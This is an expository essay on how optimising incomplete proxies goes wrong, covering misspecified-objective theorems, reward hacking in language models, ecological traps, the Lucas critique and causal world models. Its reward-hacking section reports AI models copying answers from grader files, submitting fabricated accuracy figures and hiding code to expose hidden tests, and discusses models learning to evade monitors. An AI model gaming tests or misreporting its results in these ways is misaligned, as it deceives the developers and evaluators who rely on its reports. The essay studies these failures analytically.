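Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this competition in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. The state of the world is a list of attributes, and the designer's utility rises with each of them. Increasing any attribute uses up a limited resource, such as money, time or screen space. Each attribute also has a minimum level. The proxy rises with some attributes and leaves out the others, and the robot changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

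Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it, use the freed resource to increase an included attribute, and raise the proxy further.

An optimiser lowers every omitted attribute whenever doing so frees something it can use, so the robot's errors have a known direction. By contrast, the details a builder leaves out of an estimate may raise the cost of one house and lower the cost of the next. The proxy in this model perfectly measures the attributes it includes, so this problem is separate from heavy-tailed errors in a score.

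Their main example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose also that no attribute can fall below zero. The best state has each attribute at 5, for a utility of 20.

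Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the designer rewards only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1, well-being and diversity each start at 7, and the system always takes resources equally from the two omitted attributes.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
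| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first, because the system starts with too little revenue and engagement. Further optimisation takes the system past the best state and leaves the designer worse off than at the start. Most of the damage comes late. Between the last two rows, utility falls by 1.86 while the proxy rises by only 0.14.

The outcome also depends on how many attributes the proxy includes and on the starting state. If the designer could measure three attributes, the system would end with about 5.8 of each and a utility of 17.3, which is better than the starting state. With only one, it would end with a utility of 10. A new system with 1 of every attribute has a utility of 4, so even the two-attribute proxy would improve it.

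### How far utility can fall

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push utility below any given level. Resources must be limited so that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or very bad. An omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough to cause such a loss.

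They give a sufficient condition for the first requirement based on what they call sensitivity, which is the utility gained from slightly more of an attribute divided by the resource that increase uses. The requirement holds if the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, if increasing any attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resource, and if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero, without ever rising, as the attribute grows.

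Suppose two attributes share a fixed budget, so that adding a unit to one takes a unit from the other. Both start at 0, and an attribute at level *s* is worth 1 − e^(−*s*). The proxy includes only the first, so a robot maximizing it lowers the second as far as possible. If the second can fall no lower than −1, total utility drops from 0 to about −1.1. If it can fall to −5, utility drops to about −146. The included attribute contributes at most 1, while each further unit taken from the omitted one does more harm than the last. If each attribute were instead worth exactly its level, every gain would equal the matching loss, and utility would stay at 0 however many units the robot moved.

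The recommender does not meet these conditions, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as an instance of the second theorem. If attributes can be negative, raising one from −3 to −2 reduces the sum of squares, which contradicts the assumption that more of an attribute always uses more of the resource. If they cannot be negative, there is a limit to how far utility can fall. The designer with two measured attributes loses the maximum possible, 1.9 compared with her starting state.

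A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), argued that the paper's results depend heavily on the assumption that utility and resource use always rise with every attribute. The same reviewer considered the second theorem little more than a restatement of its condition. This is a fair description of the mathematics, but the condition is still useful to check. Before delegating a task, a designer can ask how low each omitted attribute could go, and how bad that would be. A feed's content can't get less diverse than one kind of post repeated forever, but the harm to a community may have no limit that anyone would find acceptable.

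### Multitask incentives

Employers faced this problem long before recommenders existed. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, modelled employees who divide their effort between several tasks. In their model, a bonus for easily measured tasks draws effort away from the others. This can explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when good measures of output are available and employees respond strongly to incentives.

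Suppose an employee has 100 hours for two equally important tasks, and the value of each task is the square root of the hours she spends on it. If she divides her time equally, the total is 14.1. If a bonus for the first task leads her to spend every hour on it, the total is 10. With a fixed wage she might work less, but if she still divides her time equally, the employer does better than with the bonus as long as she works more than 50 hours.

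Wang and Huang apply this model to AI agents. They assume that an agent responds partly to its evaluation and partly to the designer's objective, which it has absorbed to some extent in training. If λ is the share of its motive that comes from the evaluation, the agent behaves as if it gave each attribute the weight

measured attribute: λ × reward weight + (1 − λ) × true weight

unmeasured attribute: (1 − λ) × true weight

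Whenever λ is between 0 and 1 and some attributes are unmeasured, the agent provably spends no more effort on those attributes than the designer would choose, and produces less total value than it could have.

The proof does not determine how large the loss is. If the same two tasks each have a true weight of 1, the reward gives the measured task a weight of 1, and λ is one half, the agent's weights are 1 and 0.5. With square-root returns, the best effort for each task is proportional to the square of its weight, so the agent spends 80 of its 100 hours on the measured task and 20 on the other. The total value is 13.4 instead of 14.1, a loss of about 5 per cent. As λ approaches 1, the agent spends nearly all its time on the measured task and the loss approaches 29 per cent.

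The error in the first case is systematic, since the agent neglects the same task every time, but the designer still gets 95 per cent of the possible value. Near the best division of time, an extra hour adds almost as much value on either task, so moving some hours from one to the other loses little. The loss grows when the evaluation has higher stakes. With a reward weight of 3 and the same λ, the agent splits its time 94 to 6, and the designer loses 14 per cent of the possible value.

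Wang and Huang propose a distortion index to predict where an agent will go wrong. The index is the agent's weight for an attribute divided by the attribute's true weight. If human raters reward pleasant answers more than the designer would and accurate ones less, the index is higher for pleasantness than for accuracy, and the agent should become sycophantic. If raters favour long answers, the agent should become wordy.

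Whether a measured attribute gets too much or too little effort depends on how its index compares with the others. They also claim, incorrectly, that it gets too much if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. If the reward weight for the measured task were 0.8, its index would be 0.9 and the unmeasured task's index would still be 0.5. The agent would then spend 76 of its 100 hours on the measured task, when the designer would choose 50.

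The index also needs a list of the attributes and their true weights, so it cannot flag an attribute the designer has not thought of. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) turned the idea into software that checks how well a set of tests covers each listed attribute. A separate experiment in the same paper suggests that a reward model's inner workings are hard to read. In two open reward models, the parts that appeared to contribute most to a score were not the ones whose replacement changed it most (the rank correlations were −0.26 and −0.03).

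### More tools and more capable agents

Wang and Huang also argue that reward hacking gets worse without limit as designers give an agent more tools. Their argument requires an additional axiom, that each tool adds an attribute and that a fixed share of tool pairs each add another, such as whether the agent passed one tool's output correctly to the other. The number of attributes then grows with the square of the number of tools. If the resources for evaluation grow more slowly than that, the share of attributes that evaluation covers approaches zero.

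This follows from the axiom, but how fast it happens depends on how many pairs of tools interact. Suppose the evaluation covers five attributes per tool. If every pair interacts, 100 tools create 5,050 attributes and the evaluation covers 10 per cent of them. If only one pair in ten interacts, they create 595 and the evaluation covers 84 per cent.

Loss does not necessarily grow as the reward covers a smaller share of the attributes. Wang and Huang assume that distortion always increases as coverage falls, but their earlier proof does not establish this. The table continues the square-root example, with equally valuable attributes, a λ of one half, and every pair of tools interacting. In one version, each measured attribute keeps a reward weight of 1. In the other, the designer raises the weights as coverage falls, so that the total weight on the measured attributes equals the total weight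 on all attributes in her true objective.

| Tools | Attributes | Share covered | Loss with fixed weights | Loss with increased weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 91% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 10% | 3.5% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

When the weights on measured attributes are fixed, the loss never exceeds 6 per cent. It shrinks when the evaluation covers almost nothing, because there are then few measured attributes to attract effort. When those weights are increased, pessimism about the omitted attributes is justified. The danger comes more from rewarding a few measured attributes heavily than from leaving many unmeasured.

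Wang and Huang label their last claim a conjecture. Below some level of capability, an agent would spend all its effort on the work. Above that level, further work would bring so little extra reward that the agent would gain more by making its output harder to evaluate. If so, a more capable agent could be worth less to the designer. They have only a partial argument for this threshold. It assumes that evaluation never improves as agents become more capable, but developers can also use capable models as evaluators.

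### Where the argument does not apply

The first theorem depends on the robot being able to trade an omitted attribute for an included one. It can't do this if the same effort produces both. For example, careful reasoning may make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, so an agent rewarded only for accuracy may also become more coherent.

If each hour on the measured task also counts as a quarter of an hour on the unmeasured one, an agent driven entirely by the measure achieves 15.0 out of a best possible 15.3. The loss falls from 29 per cent to less than 2. Wang and Huang accept that shared production weakens their result but maintain that it removes the distortion only if an unmeasured attribute is perfectly correlated with a measured one. In this example a partial link is enough, because if each hour counts as half an hour on the other task, the designer herself would choose to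 spend all 100 hours on the measured one, and there is no loss.

Slack resources also help, as they do for a robot with enough battery for every room. But an agent whose proxy always rewards more of the included attributes will eventually use up any slack. The designer can prevent this by giving no extra reward for an attribute beyond a certain level. If the recommender received no extra reward for revenue or engagement above 5, it could stop there and leave 5 of each omitted attribute, which is the best state. The first theorem doesn't cover such a proxy, since it assumes that more of an included attribute always raises the score. This solution requires the designer to know roughly where to set the limit. It also requires the recommender to take only what it needs from the omitted attributes, although the proxy gives it no reason to either waste or protect them once it has reached the limit.

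A proxy can also depend on attributes that it does not explicitly include. Suppose the designer adds a survey asking users whether their time was well spent, and the answers reflect diversity and well-being at a fraction *c* of their true weight. The table shows where the recommender ends up.

| Weight on diversity and well-being, *c* | Final utility |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14.1 |
| 0.1 | 15.5 |
| 0.2 | 16.6 |
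| 0.5 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 20.0 |

Giving these attributes a fifth of their proper weight is enough to leave the designer better off than at the start, and half is enough for 95 per cent of the maximum. Leaving an attribute out is therefore much worse than underweighting it. This is encouraging for reward models that learn from human judgments, because they may give many attributes a little weight. But the survey works only as long as its link to well-being continues to hold under optimisation. If the recommender learned to show users the survey just after something funny, the proxy would rise while *c* fell.

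### Holding omitted attributes fixed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes to their model prevent the loss. One requires the robot to keep every omitted attribute at its current level, so utility can change only through the included attributes. If the proxy assigns those attributes the same value as the designer does, any increase in the proxy increases utility by the same amount.

This is safe but can be useless. The recommender that starts with 7 of each omitted attribute has used 98 of its 100 units of resource on them, so it cannot improve revenue and engagement. If it started with 5 of each omitted attribute and 1 of each included one, it could raise utility from 12 to the maximum of 20.

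The robot would also have to know which attributes to hold fixed, but the designer could not list them. Researchers have therefore tried to limit the robot's impact on the world as a whole. For example, Armstrong and Levinstein, whom Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite, proposed a large penalty for making the world differ from what it would have been without the robot.

That comparison avoids an objection to freezing attributes at their current levels. One of the NeurIPS reviewers gave the example of a garden with a growing tree whose height is left out of the proxy. A robot that had to keep the height constant would keep cutting the tree back. The reviewer concluded that freezing attributes works only in a world where nothing changes unless the robot changes it. A robot that had to match what would have happened without it could let the tree grow, but it would need to predict accurately what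 would have happened.

### Revising the proxy

In the other remedy, the designer checks the state at regular intervals and replaces the proxy when necessary. This guarantees nothing if the robot can be wasteful, because before the first check it might destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute to gain a tiny amount of an included one. The designer's best guarantee is then to switch the robot off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only as far as it needs to.

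The designer should then reward the attributes with the highest sensitivity in the current state. As long as the robot stays close to that state, any increase in the proxy increases utility. At the recommender's starting point, an extra unit of resource adds seven times as much utility when it goes to revenue or engagement as when it goes to diversity or well-being, so the original proxy is the right one at first. The four sensitivities become equal when every attribute reaches 5, and the designer should stop there. If she checks late and finds revenue and engagement at 6, the other two will be at about 3.7 and utility at 19.5. She can then reward diversity and well-being until the system returns to the best state. If the recommender reaches its final state before her first check, utility will have fallen to 14.1.

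Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. At each check, the designer rewards only the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the robot holds the rest fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to the best possible state if utility and the resource limit are suitably smooth and curved. In the recommender, the designer could first reward revenue and diversity, which would move them from 1 and 7 to 5 and 5 and raise utility from 16 to 18. Doing the same with engagement and well-being would raise utility to 20. She never has to put all four attributes into one proxy, so a series of short messages can replace a long one. This matters if a safe fixed reward function would need a great many bits.

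The guarantee requires that the designer can recognise the most sensitive attributes. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that she would need to know her true utility function to do this, and that if she knew it, she could simply give it to the robot. The objection is right about the proofs, which build each proxy from the true function, but in practice she might not need to know the whole function. A manager who cannot state everything she wants from a website may still notice that it has become repetitive. But she would not notice an attribute that deteriorates out of sight, or one whose importance she has never considered. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for her to keep up, and must not interfere with her ability to revise its goal.

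### Evidence of reward hacking

In 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt ran an early systematic test by training agents on imperfect proxies they had written by hand for several simulated environments. According to Skalse and colleagues, optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some experiments of this kind, the true reward rose with the proxy at first and then suddenly collapsed. The recommender example shows one way this could happen without any error in the scores, since the last 1 per cent of its proxy gain removes about 12 per cent of the remaining utility.

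More recent tests concern language models that write code and use tools, where the score usually leaves out how the agent got its answer. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models tasks that they could complete honestly or through shortcuts. One task was to search a large log file for certain records, but a model instead copied the answers from a file meant for the grader. Another task was to train a classifier and report its accuracy. A model read the checking program, found that it never opened the classifier, and submitted made-up figures with an empty file.

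The share of runs with such an exploit ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning alone after the initial training on text. DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base but learned mainly from examples, had a rate of 0.6 per cent. This fits the idea that stronger optimisation of a score produces more hacking, but the two models' later training also differed in other ways. Some models that rarely cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. In 72 per cent of the exploits, the model's written reasoning explicitly justified the shortcut, often as a legitimate way to solve the problem.

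Thaman also blocked some of the shortcuts, for example by removing the agent's access to the grader's files. This cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7 per cent, which implies it fell from about 6.5 per cent to 0.8 per cent. The models completed as many tasks as before, so they could evidently have done much of the work honestly. None of the models was released after 2025. Each attempted only 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of linked tasks, so small differences between them mean little.

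The problem persists in newer models. Gui (2026) found in *Coding or Cheating?* that nearly every coding model tested tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest tasks.

Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment or broke the rules of the tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one case it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

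| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempts left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of the estimates robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the longest tasks in the set take a person about a day, so estimates of 71 or 270 hours extrapolate far beyond them. Leaving out the cheating attempts also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Even the lowest estimate may be misleading, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to complete it honestly.

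METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so these rates reflect the instructions as well as the model. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. METR found it reassuring that the cheating was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had reported other misbehaviour, since this suggested that more serious problems would also come to light. It would be more worried if later models showed far less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A developer who trains a model until the monitors find nothing is using the monitors' reports as a proxy that leaves out undetected misbehaviour.

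## Rules that fail when the environment changes

Suppose an edible brown mushroom is worth +10 to a forager and a poisonous lookalike is worth −50. If one in ten is poisonous, eating every brown mushroom earns her an average of +4 each. If a few wet years raise that share to three in ten, the average falls to 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8, so she should leave them all. But the mushrooms look the same as before, so she keeps eating them and overestimates their value by an average of 12.

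Brownness was a useful cue because most of the brown mushrooms in her wood belonged to an edible species, not because the colour itself made them safe. She could ignore the species only while most brown mushrooms were edible. If the lookalikes had died out instead, she would have underestimated the value of each brown mushroom by 6, but eating them would still have been right. A change in the share of lookalikes can make her estimate too high or too low, but her rule fails only when that share rises above one in six.

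### Ecological traps

Animals can make the same mistake with cues that their ancestors relied on. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) defines an evolutionary trap as a case where, after a sudden change, a cue is no longer followed by the results it used to be, so animals that respond to it survive or reproduce less well. In an ecological trap, the animal uses the cue to choose where to live.

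*A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence* (Robertson and Hutto, 2006) describes birds that settle where the leaves are freshest, because insects will be plentiful there later. Suppose pairs in two similar woods each raise three chicks, until foresters spray one wood and pairs there raise only one chick. If the woods still look alike, half the birds settle in each and the average falls to two chicks per pair. Robertson and Hutto call this an equal-preference trap. If the spray also makes the leaves glisten, so that every pair chooses the sprayed wood, the average falls to one. This is a severe trap, and a bird would do better by choosing at random. A trap can also arise when a poor habitat becomes more attractive without getting worse.

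To demonstrate a trap, a researcher has to show three things:

1. The animals prefer one habitat, or like two equally.
2. Their survival or reproduction differs between the habitats.
3. They do worse in the habitat they prefer, or in one of the two they like equally.

Robertson and Hutto applied these tests to 45 papers that had claimed to find a trap or that other researchers had cited as evidence of one. Only eight had a reasonable measure of preference. Many of the others relied on counts of animals or nests, but a habitat may be crowded because dominant animals have driven the rest out of a better one. Five papers passed all three tests, and only three of those used replicated plots. Robertson and Hutto conclude that traps are rare, hard to detect, or both.

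One of the strongest cases concerns mayflies, which find water by the horizontally polarised light it reflects. Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, found that asphalt reflects similar light and lures mating swarms. Robertson and Hutto report that some asphalt attracted mayflies more strongly than a stream did in field experiments, and that none of the eggs laid on it survive. In another experiment, Weldon and Haddad created clearings with different amounts of forest edge. Older male indigo buntings preferred clearings with more edge, but birds nested less successfully there, presumably because edges also attract predators.

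The damage to a population depends on what share of its animals enter the trap. If one mayfly in 50 lays her eggs on a road, the population loses 2 per cent of its eggs, and natural selection against the habit is weak. If nearly all the mayflies do, selection is strong, but Schlaepfer and colleagues warn that the population may die out before it adapts.

### Apparent biases in natural environments

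A laboratory can also be a changed environment. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues argue in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments* (2014) that many apparent biases come from rules that work well in nature, where conditions vary but tend to persist for a while. For example, honeybees trained on a 50 per cent sugar solution are more likely to abandon a 20 per cent solution than bees that have only ever had the weaker one. A bee in a meadow that recently found richer flowers may have good reason to look for them again, but in the experiment the earlier solution does not predict what the bee will find next.

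An animal might do best to behave as if predators were rarer than they are on average. Suppose it must survive 100 days to breed, and predators are equally likely to be few or many. A cautious animal finds less food, so it does slightly worse than a bold one when predators are few.

| | Bold | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Daily survival with few predators | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Daily survival with many predators | 90% | 93% |
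| Average daily survival | 94.95% | 96.25% |
| Chance of surviving 100 days if predator numbers stay the same throughout | 45% | 30% |
| Chance of surviving 100 days if predator numbers vary at random each day | 0.6% | 2.2% |

If predator numbers stay similar from day to day, an animal surrounded by many predators will almost certainly die whatever it does, so its behaviour matters only when predators are few. Boldness is therefore the better policy, even though caution gives a higher average daily survival. An experimenter who varied the danger at random each day would see the bold animal as irrationally optimistic.

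This kind of explanation is easy to produce after the fact, because a modeller can keep adding complications until a known bias becomes optimal. Fawcett and colleagues recognise the danger of "adaptive storytelling" and ask for models that predict which species should show a bias. They expect some biases to be stronger in animals that eat nectar or fruit, which come in short-lived clumps, than in grazers. Researchers have found the honeybees' response to a worsening reward in starlings and several mammals, but not in goldfish, toads or pigeons. Fawcett and colleagues say these differences could reflect either the animals' environments or inherited constraints on their nervous systems.

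### The Lucas critique

Sometimes the agent's own policy breaks the regularity it relied on. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument about governments. As Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, described the standard method, economists used past data to estimate an equation of the form

next state = *F*(current state, policy, θ, random shocks)

They then changed the policy and calculated the result with the same θ. But θ summarises how people make decisions, which depends partly on the policy they expect.

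In Lucas's model of inflation, a firm that sees the price of its product rise can't tell whether demand for that product has increased or all prices are rising. It assumes a bit of both, so it produces more whenever inflation is higher than expected:

output above normal = β*k* × (inflation − expected inflation)

Here β measures how strongly firms respond to a rise in their own price relative to other prices, and *k* is the share of an unexpected price rise that they attribute to demand for their own product.

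Suppose β*k* is 0.5 and people expect inflation of 2 per cent. In a year with 4 per cent inflation, output is 1 per cent above normal. After many such years, a government might conclude that keeping inflation at 4 per cent would permanently raise output by 1 per cent. But once people expect 4 per cent, firms stop mistaking general inflation for higher demand, and the gain disappears.

Making inflation more erratic would also weaken the link. In the model, *k* is the variance of relative prices divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of unexpected changes in the general price level. If the two variances are equal, *k* is one half. If the variance of unexpected changes then triples, *k* falls to a quarter, and the same surprise raises output by half as much.

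The standard method can also underestimate a policy's effect. Suppose a machine costs £100 and loses 15 per cent of its value in a year, and the firm's cost of capital is 14 per cent. Owning the machine for a year costs £114 − £85 = £29. A permanent tax credit of 10 per cent lowers both the purchase price and next year's resale price by a tenth, so it saves the firm £2.90. If the credit lasts only this year, the firm pays £90 now and will have a machine worth £85 next year, so owning it for the year costs £102.60 − £85 = £17.60. The temporary credit saves £11.40, nearly four times as much.

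Lucas used the same rates to criticise Hall and Jorgenson's estimates, which implicitly treated tax credits as permanent. He calculated that a credit that typically lasts one year and then disappears for five has about 4.5 times the effect on investment that their method would give. The multiple exceeds four because firms also delay purchases in the years without a credit, in case one is coming. He thought a more realistic account of delays in investment would reduce the multiple somewhat.

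A model can therefore forecast well under the existing policy and still be a poor guide to a new one, depending on the size of the change. In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, Rudebusch (2002) simulated an economy in which people anticipate policy and the central bank changes its rule about as much as the US Federal Reserve had. He then fitted a model that left out expectations, and its estimates remained fairly stable. He suggests that the historical changes may have been too small, or their effect on the estimates too weak, to detect in a sample of that length. Lindé (2001) found significant shifts in a similar exercise, but Rudebusch considers the economy and policy rules in that simulation less realistic. Rudebusch's result supports using models without expectations for modest changes in monetary policy, but not for a change larger than any in the data.

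### What an agent must know to cope with change

The forager and the government both relied on a correlation without knowing what produced it. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent can't rely on correlations in this way and still perform well under a wide enough range of changes. It needs a causal model, which specifies which variables directly affect which others, and how probable each value of a variable is given its direct causes. An agent can use a causal model to predict the effect of an intervention, which it can't do with only a list of correlations. Suppose someone dyes every mushroom in the wood brown and tells the forager. If she knows that colour doesn't affect whether a mushroom is poisonous, she can work out that she can no longer use colour to judge which mushrooms are safe.

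The theorem has four main conditions:

1. The agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine its reward. Eating a mushroom, for example, doesn't change whether it is poisonous.
2. The best policy is not the same in every possible environment.
3. The agent does well after every change in a large class. The class includes fixing any variable at some value, or remapping its values by a rule that ignores the other variables, as well as every random mixture of such changes.
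4. The agent knows which change has occurred.

The agent's regret is the expected reward of the best policy minus that of its own. If its regret is zero after every change in the class, an observer who knows its reward function can reconstruct the exact causal model of everything that affects the reward from the agent's policies alone. If the regret is small, the observer may miss weak causal links, and the errors in the reconstructed probabilities are at most roughly proportional to the regret. The theorem fails only when the probabilities or rewards are finely tuned.

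The proof works by finding mixtures of changes at which the agent switches from one action to another. Suppose we tell the forager that we have replaced a fraction *q* of the brown mushrooms, chosen at random, with lookalikes. If the original share of lookalikes was *p*, it is now *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*, and she should stop eating when that share reaches one in six. If she stops at *q* = 7.4 per cent, we can deduce that *p* is 10 per cent, even if she has never stated a probability. If we then make the wood wetter and she stops at a smaller *q*, we learn that moisture increases the share of lookalikes.

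If her regret can be as high as 0.6 per mushroom, she could switch when the share of lookalikes is one percentage point too high or too low, so our estimate of *p* could be off by about one point. Doubling the regret limit would roughly double the possible error.

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model can find a good policy after any such change. But the agent has to know what has changed. A forager with a perfect causal model of her woods would still eat the mushrooms if she didn't know that the lookalikes had multiplied.

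The theorem implies that an agent too small to hold an accurate model of everything that affects its reward will perform noticeably worse than the best policy after at least one change in the class. We can't infer which change that is, or whether it will ever happen.

### Extensions and limits of the theorem

The first condition excludes most series of decisions, because an agent's earlier actions usually affect its later circumstances. Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to such cases, since the condition mainly simplifies the proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) lists a follow-up, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, whose title claims this extension.

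Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can achieve many goals, rather than one that copes with many changes to its environment. They argue that an agent able to achieve a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can extract this model from the agent's policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend this result to agents that cannot see the whole state.

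These results are easy to overstate because they use "has learned a model" in a narrow sense. In the 2024 theorem, it means that the agent's policies contain the same information as the model. The agent doesn't have to store a diagram of causes or consult one when it acts. A giant table listing the right action for every change would qualify. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that "world model" has no settled meaning and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. Richens and Everitt raise a similar problem with the good regulator theorem of 1970. People often cite it as proof that any good controller must contain a model of what it controls, but it shows only that some best controller responds in a fixed way to the system's state, and that response could be trivial.

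The third condition is also demanding, since no real agent performs well after every possible change to every variable. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have less complete causal knowledge. For example, if the share of lookalikes is always 10 per cent after a dry spring and 30 per cent after a wet one, the forager needs only the rule "eat after a dry spring, leave after a wet one". She doesn't have to know whether rain helps the lookalikes or harms the edible species.

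Even that rule may not be worth learning. If one spring in 20 is wet, always eating earns an average of 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 8 = 3.4 per mushroom, and checking the spring weather raises this to 3.8. If checking takes time or effort worth more than 0.4 per mushroom, she should ignore the weather and always eat. Higginson, Fawcett and Houston (2015), in *Evolution of a flexible rule for foraging that copes with environmental variation*, similarly argue that natural selection balances the benefits of a complex rule against its drawbacks, so we shouldn't expect animals to have the most detailed strategy possible.

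### Telling a change from bad luck

Three of the forager's last ten brown mushrooms were poisonous. If the share of poisonous lookalikes is still one in ten, she will have a run at least this bad about 7 per cent of the time, so this could easily be bad luck. Each poisonous mushroom triples the odds that the share has risen to three in ten, and each edible one multiplies them by 7/9. Ten mushrooms with three lookalikes multiply the odds by about 4.6. If she started with odds of 1 to 100, they are now about 1 to 22. If the same pattern continues until she has picked 40 mushrooms in total, they reach nearly 5 to 1.

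If *P* is the probability that the share has risen, eating a mushroom is worth 4 − 12*P* on average, so she should stop once *P* exceeds one in three, even if she isn't yet sure. If she starts with odds of 1 to 100 that the share has risen, she typically needs about 25 mushrooms in the changed wood to reach that point, and she loses 200 in total on average.

Evidence about causes can reveal a change much sooner. If a forager knows that wet springs favour lookalikes, and a very wet spring makes her think a rise in their numbers is as likely as not, she should stop before eating any. A change is also more likely if the losses began soon after an event that could explain them, occur only in situations the event affected, or are shared by other foragers in the same wood, because bad luck would not be expected to produce these patterns.

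A run of errors in one direction is weaker evidence of a permanent change if conditions normally come in spells. Fawcett and colleagues model an environment that leaves its current state with a fixed probability *c* per day, so a spell lasts 1/*c* days on average. If *c* is 0.05, the forager should expect bad spells of about 20 days, and a three-week spell doesn't mean that the wood has changed permanently. Lucas noted that economic forecasters handled runs of errors by shifting their forecasts by the average recent error. This improves the next forecast whether or not the change is permanent, but it doesn't identify the cause, so forecasters can't use it to predict the effect of a new policy.

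Delayed feedback makes this harder. If the poison takes 60 days to act and the forager eats five brown mushrooms a day, she will eat 300 before her rate of illness starts to rise, with an average total loss of 2,400. Robertson and Hutto point out that an animal often can't know the consequences of a choice at the time it has to choose. A mayfly that lays her eggs on a road dies soon afterwards, so she has no chance to learn from the result.

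Rare outcomes cause a similar delay. Suppose a disaster follows one choice in 1,000, and this rate doubles. An agent would typically need about 10,000 choices, or 27 years at one a day, to gather enough evidence to multiply by 50 the odds that the rate has changed. The forager got evidence that strong from about 25 mushrooms.

Once the forager stops eating brown mushrooms, she gets no feedback on them, just as a lender gets none on the applicants it turns down. If the lookalikes become rare again, she won't notice unless she eats a brown mushroom from time to time, and she loses an average of 8 each time she does so while three in ten are lookalikes.

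## Opponents who exploit a simplified model

A forager who can't tell edible brown mushrooms from poisonous lookalikes averages +4 per mushroom by eating them all when one in ten is poisonous. Suppose a rival can tell the two kinds apart, chooses which mushrooms she finds, and gains whatever she loses. He leaves her only poisonous ones, and she gets −50 per mushroom by following the same rule.

The value an agent loses by using an abstraction depends on how often each merged state occurs. In a passive environment, those frequencies don't depend on the agent's weaknesses, so an error that comes up once in 1,000 choices usually loses little value. An opponent who knows about the error can make it come up every time.

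### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

In game theory, a player's policy is called a strategy. A best response is a strategy that earns as much as possible against a given strategy of the other player. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by switching alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain average payoff, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that guarantee:

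exploitability = value of the game − payoff against a best response

The value of the forager's game is 0, because she can guarantee 0 by leaving every mushroom, and her rival can stop her from getting more by offering only lookalikes. Her exploitability is 50 if she eats every mushroom, 10 if she eats one in five at random, and 0 if she leaves them all. She can therefore protect herself without learning to tell the two kinds apart. But if there is no rival, she gives up 4 per mushroom by leaving them all.

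### How poker programs simplify the game

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker. Each player has two private cards, five shared cards appear during the hand, and a player can bet any number of her remaining chips. The game has more than 10^160 decision points. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that programs typically reduced these to about 10^14 abstract situations, solved the smaller game, and used its solution to play the real one.

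The programs group hands of similar strength and similar potential to improve. They also plan for only a few bet sizes, such as half the pot, the whole pot and all remaining chips, and treat any other bet as the nearest of these. If the pot holds 4 chips and the opponent bets 5, a program may respond as if the bet were 4, and the pot size it uses will be wrong for the rest of the hand.

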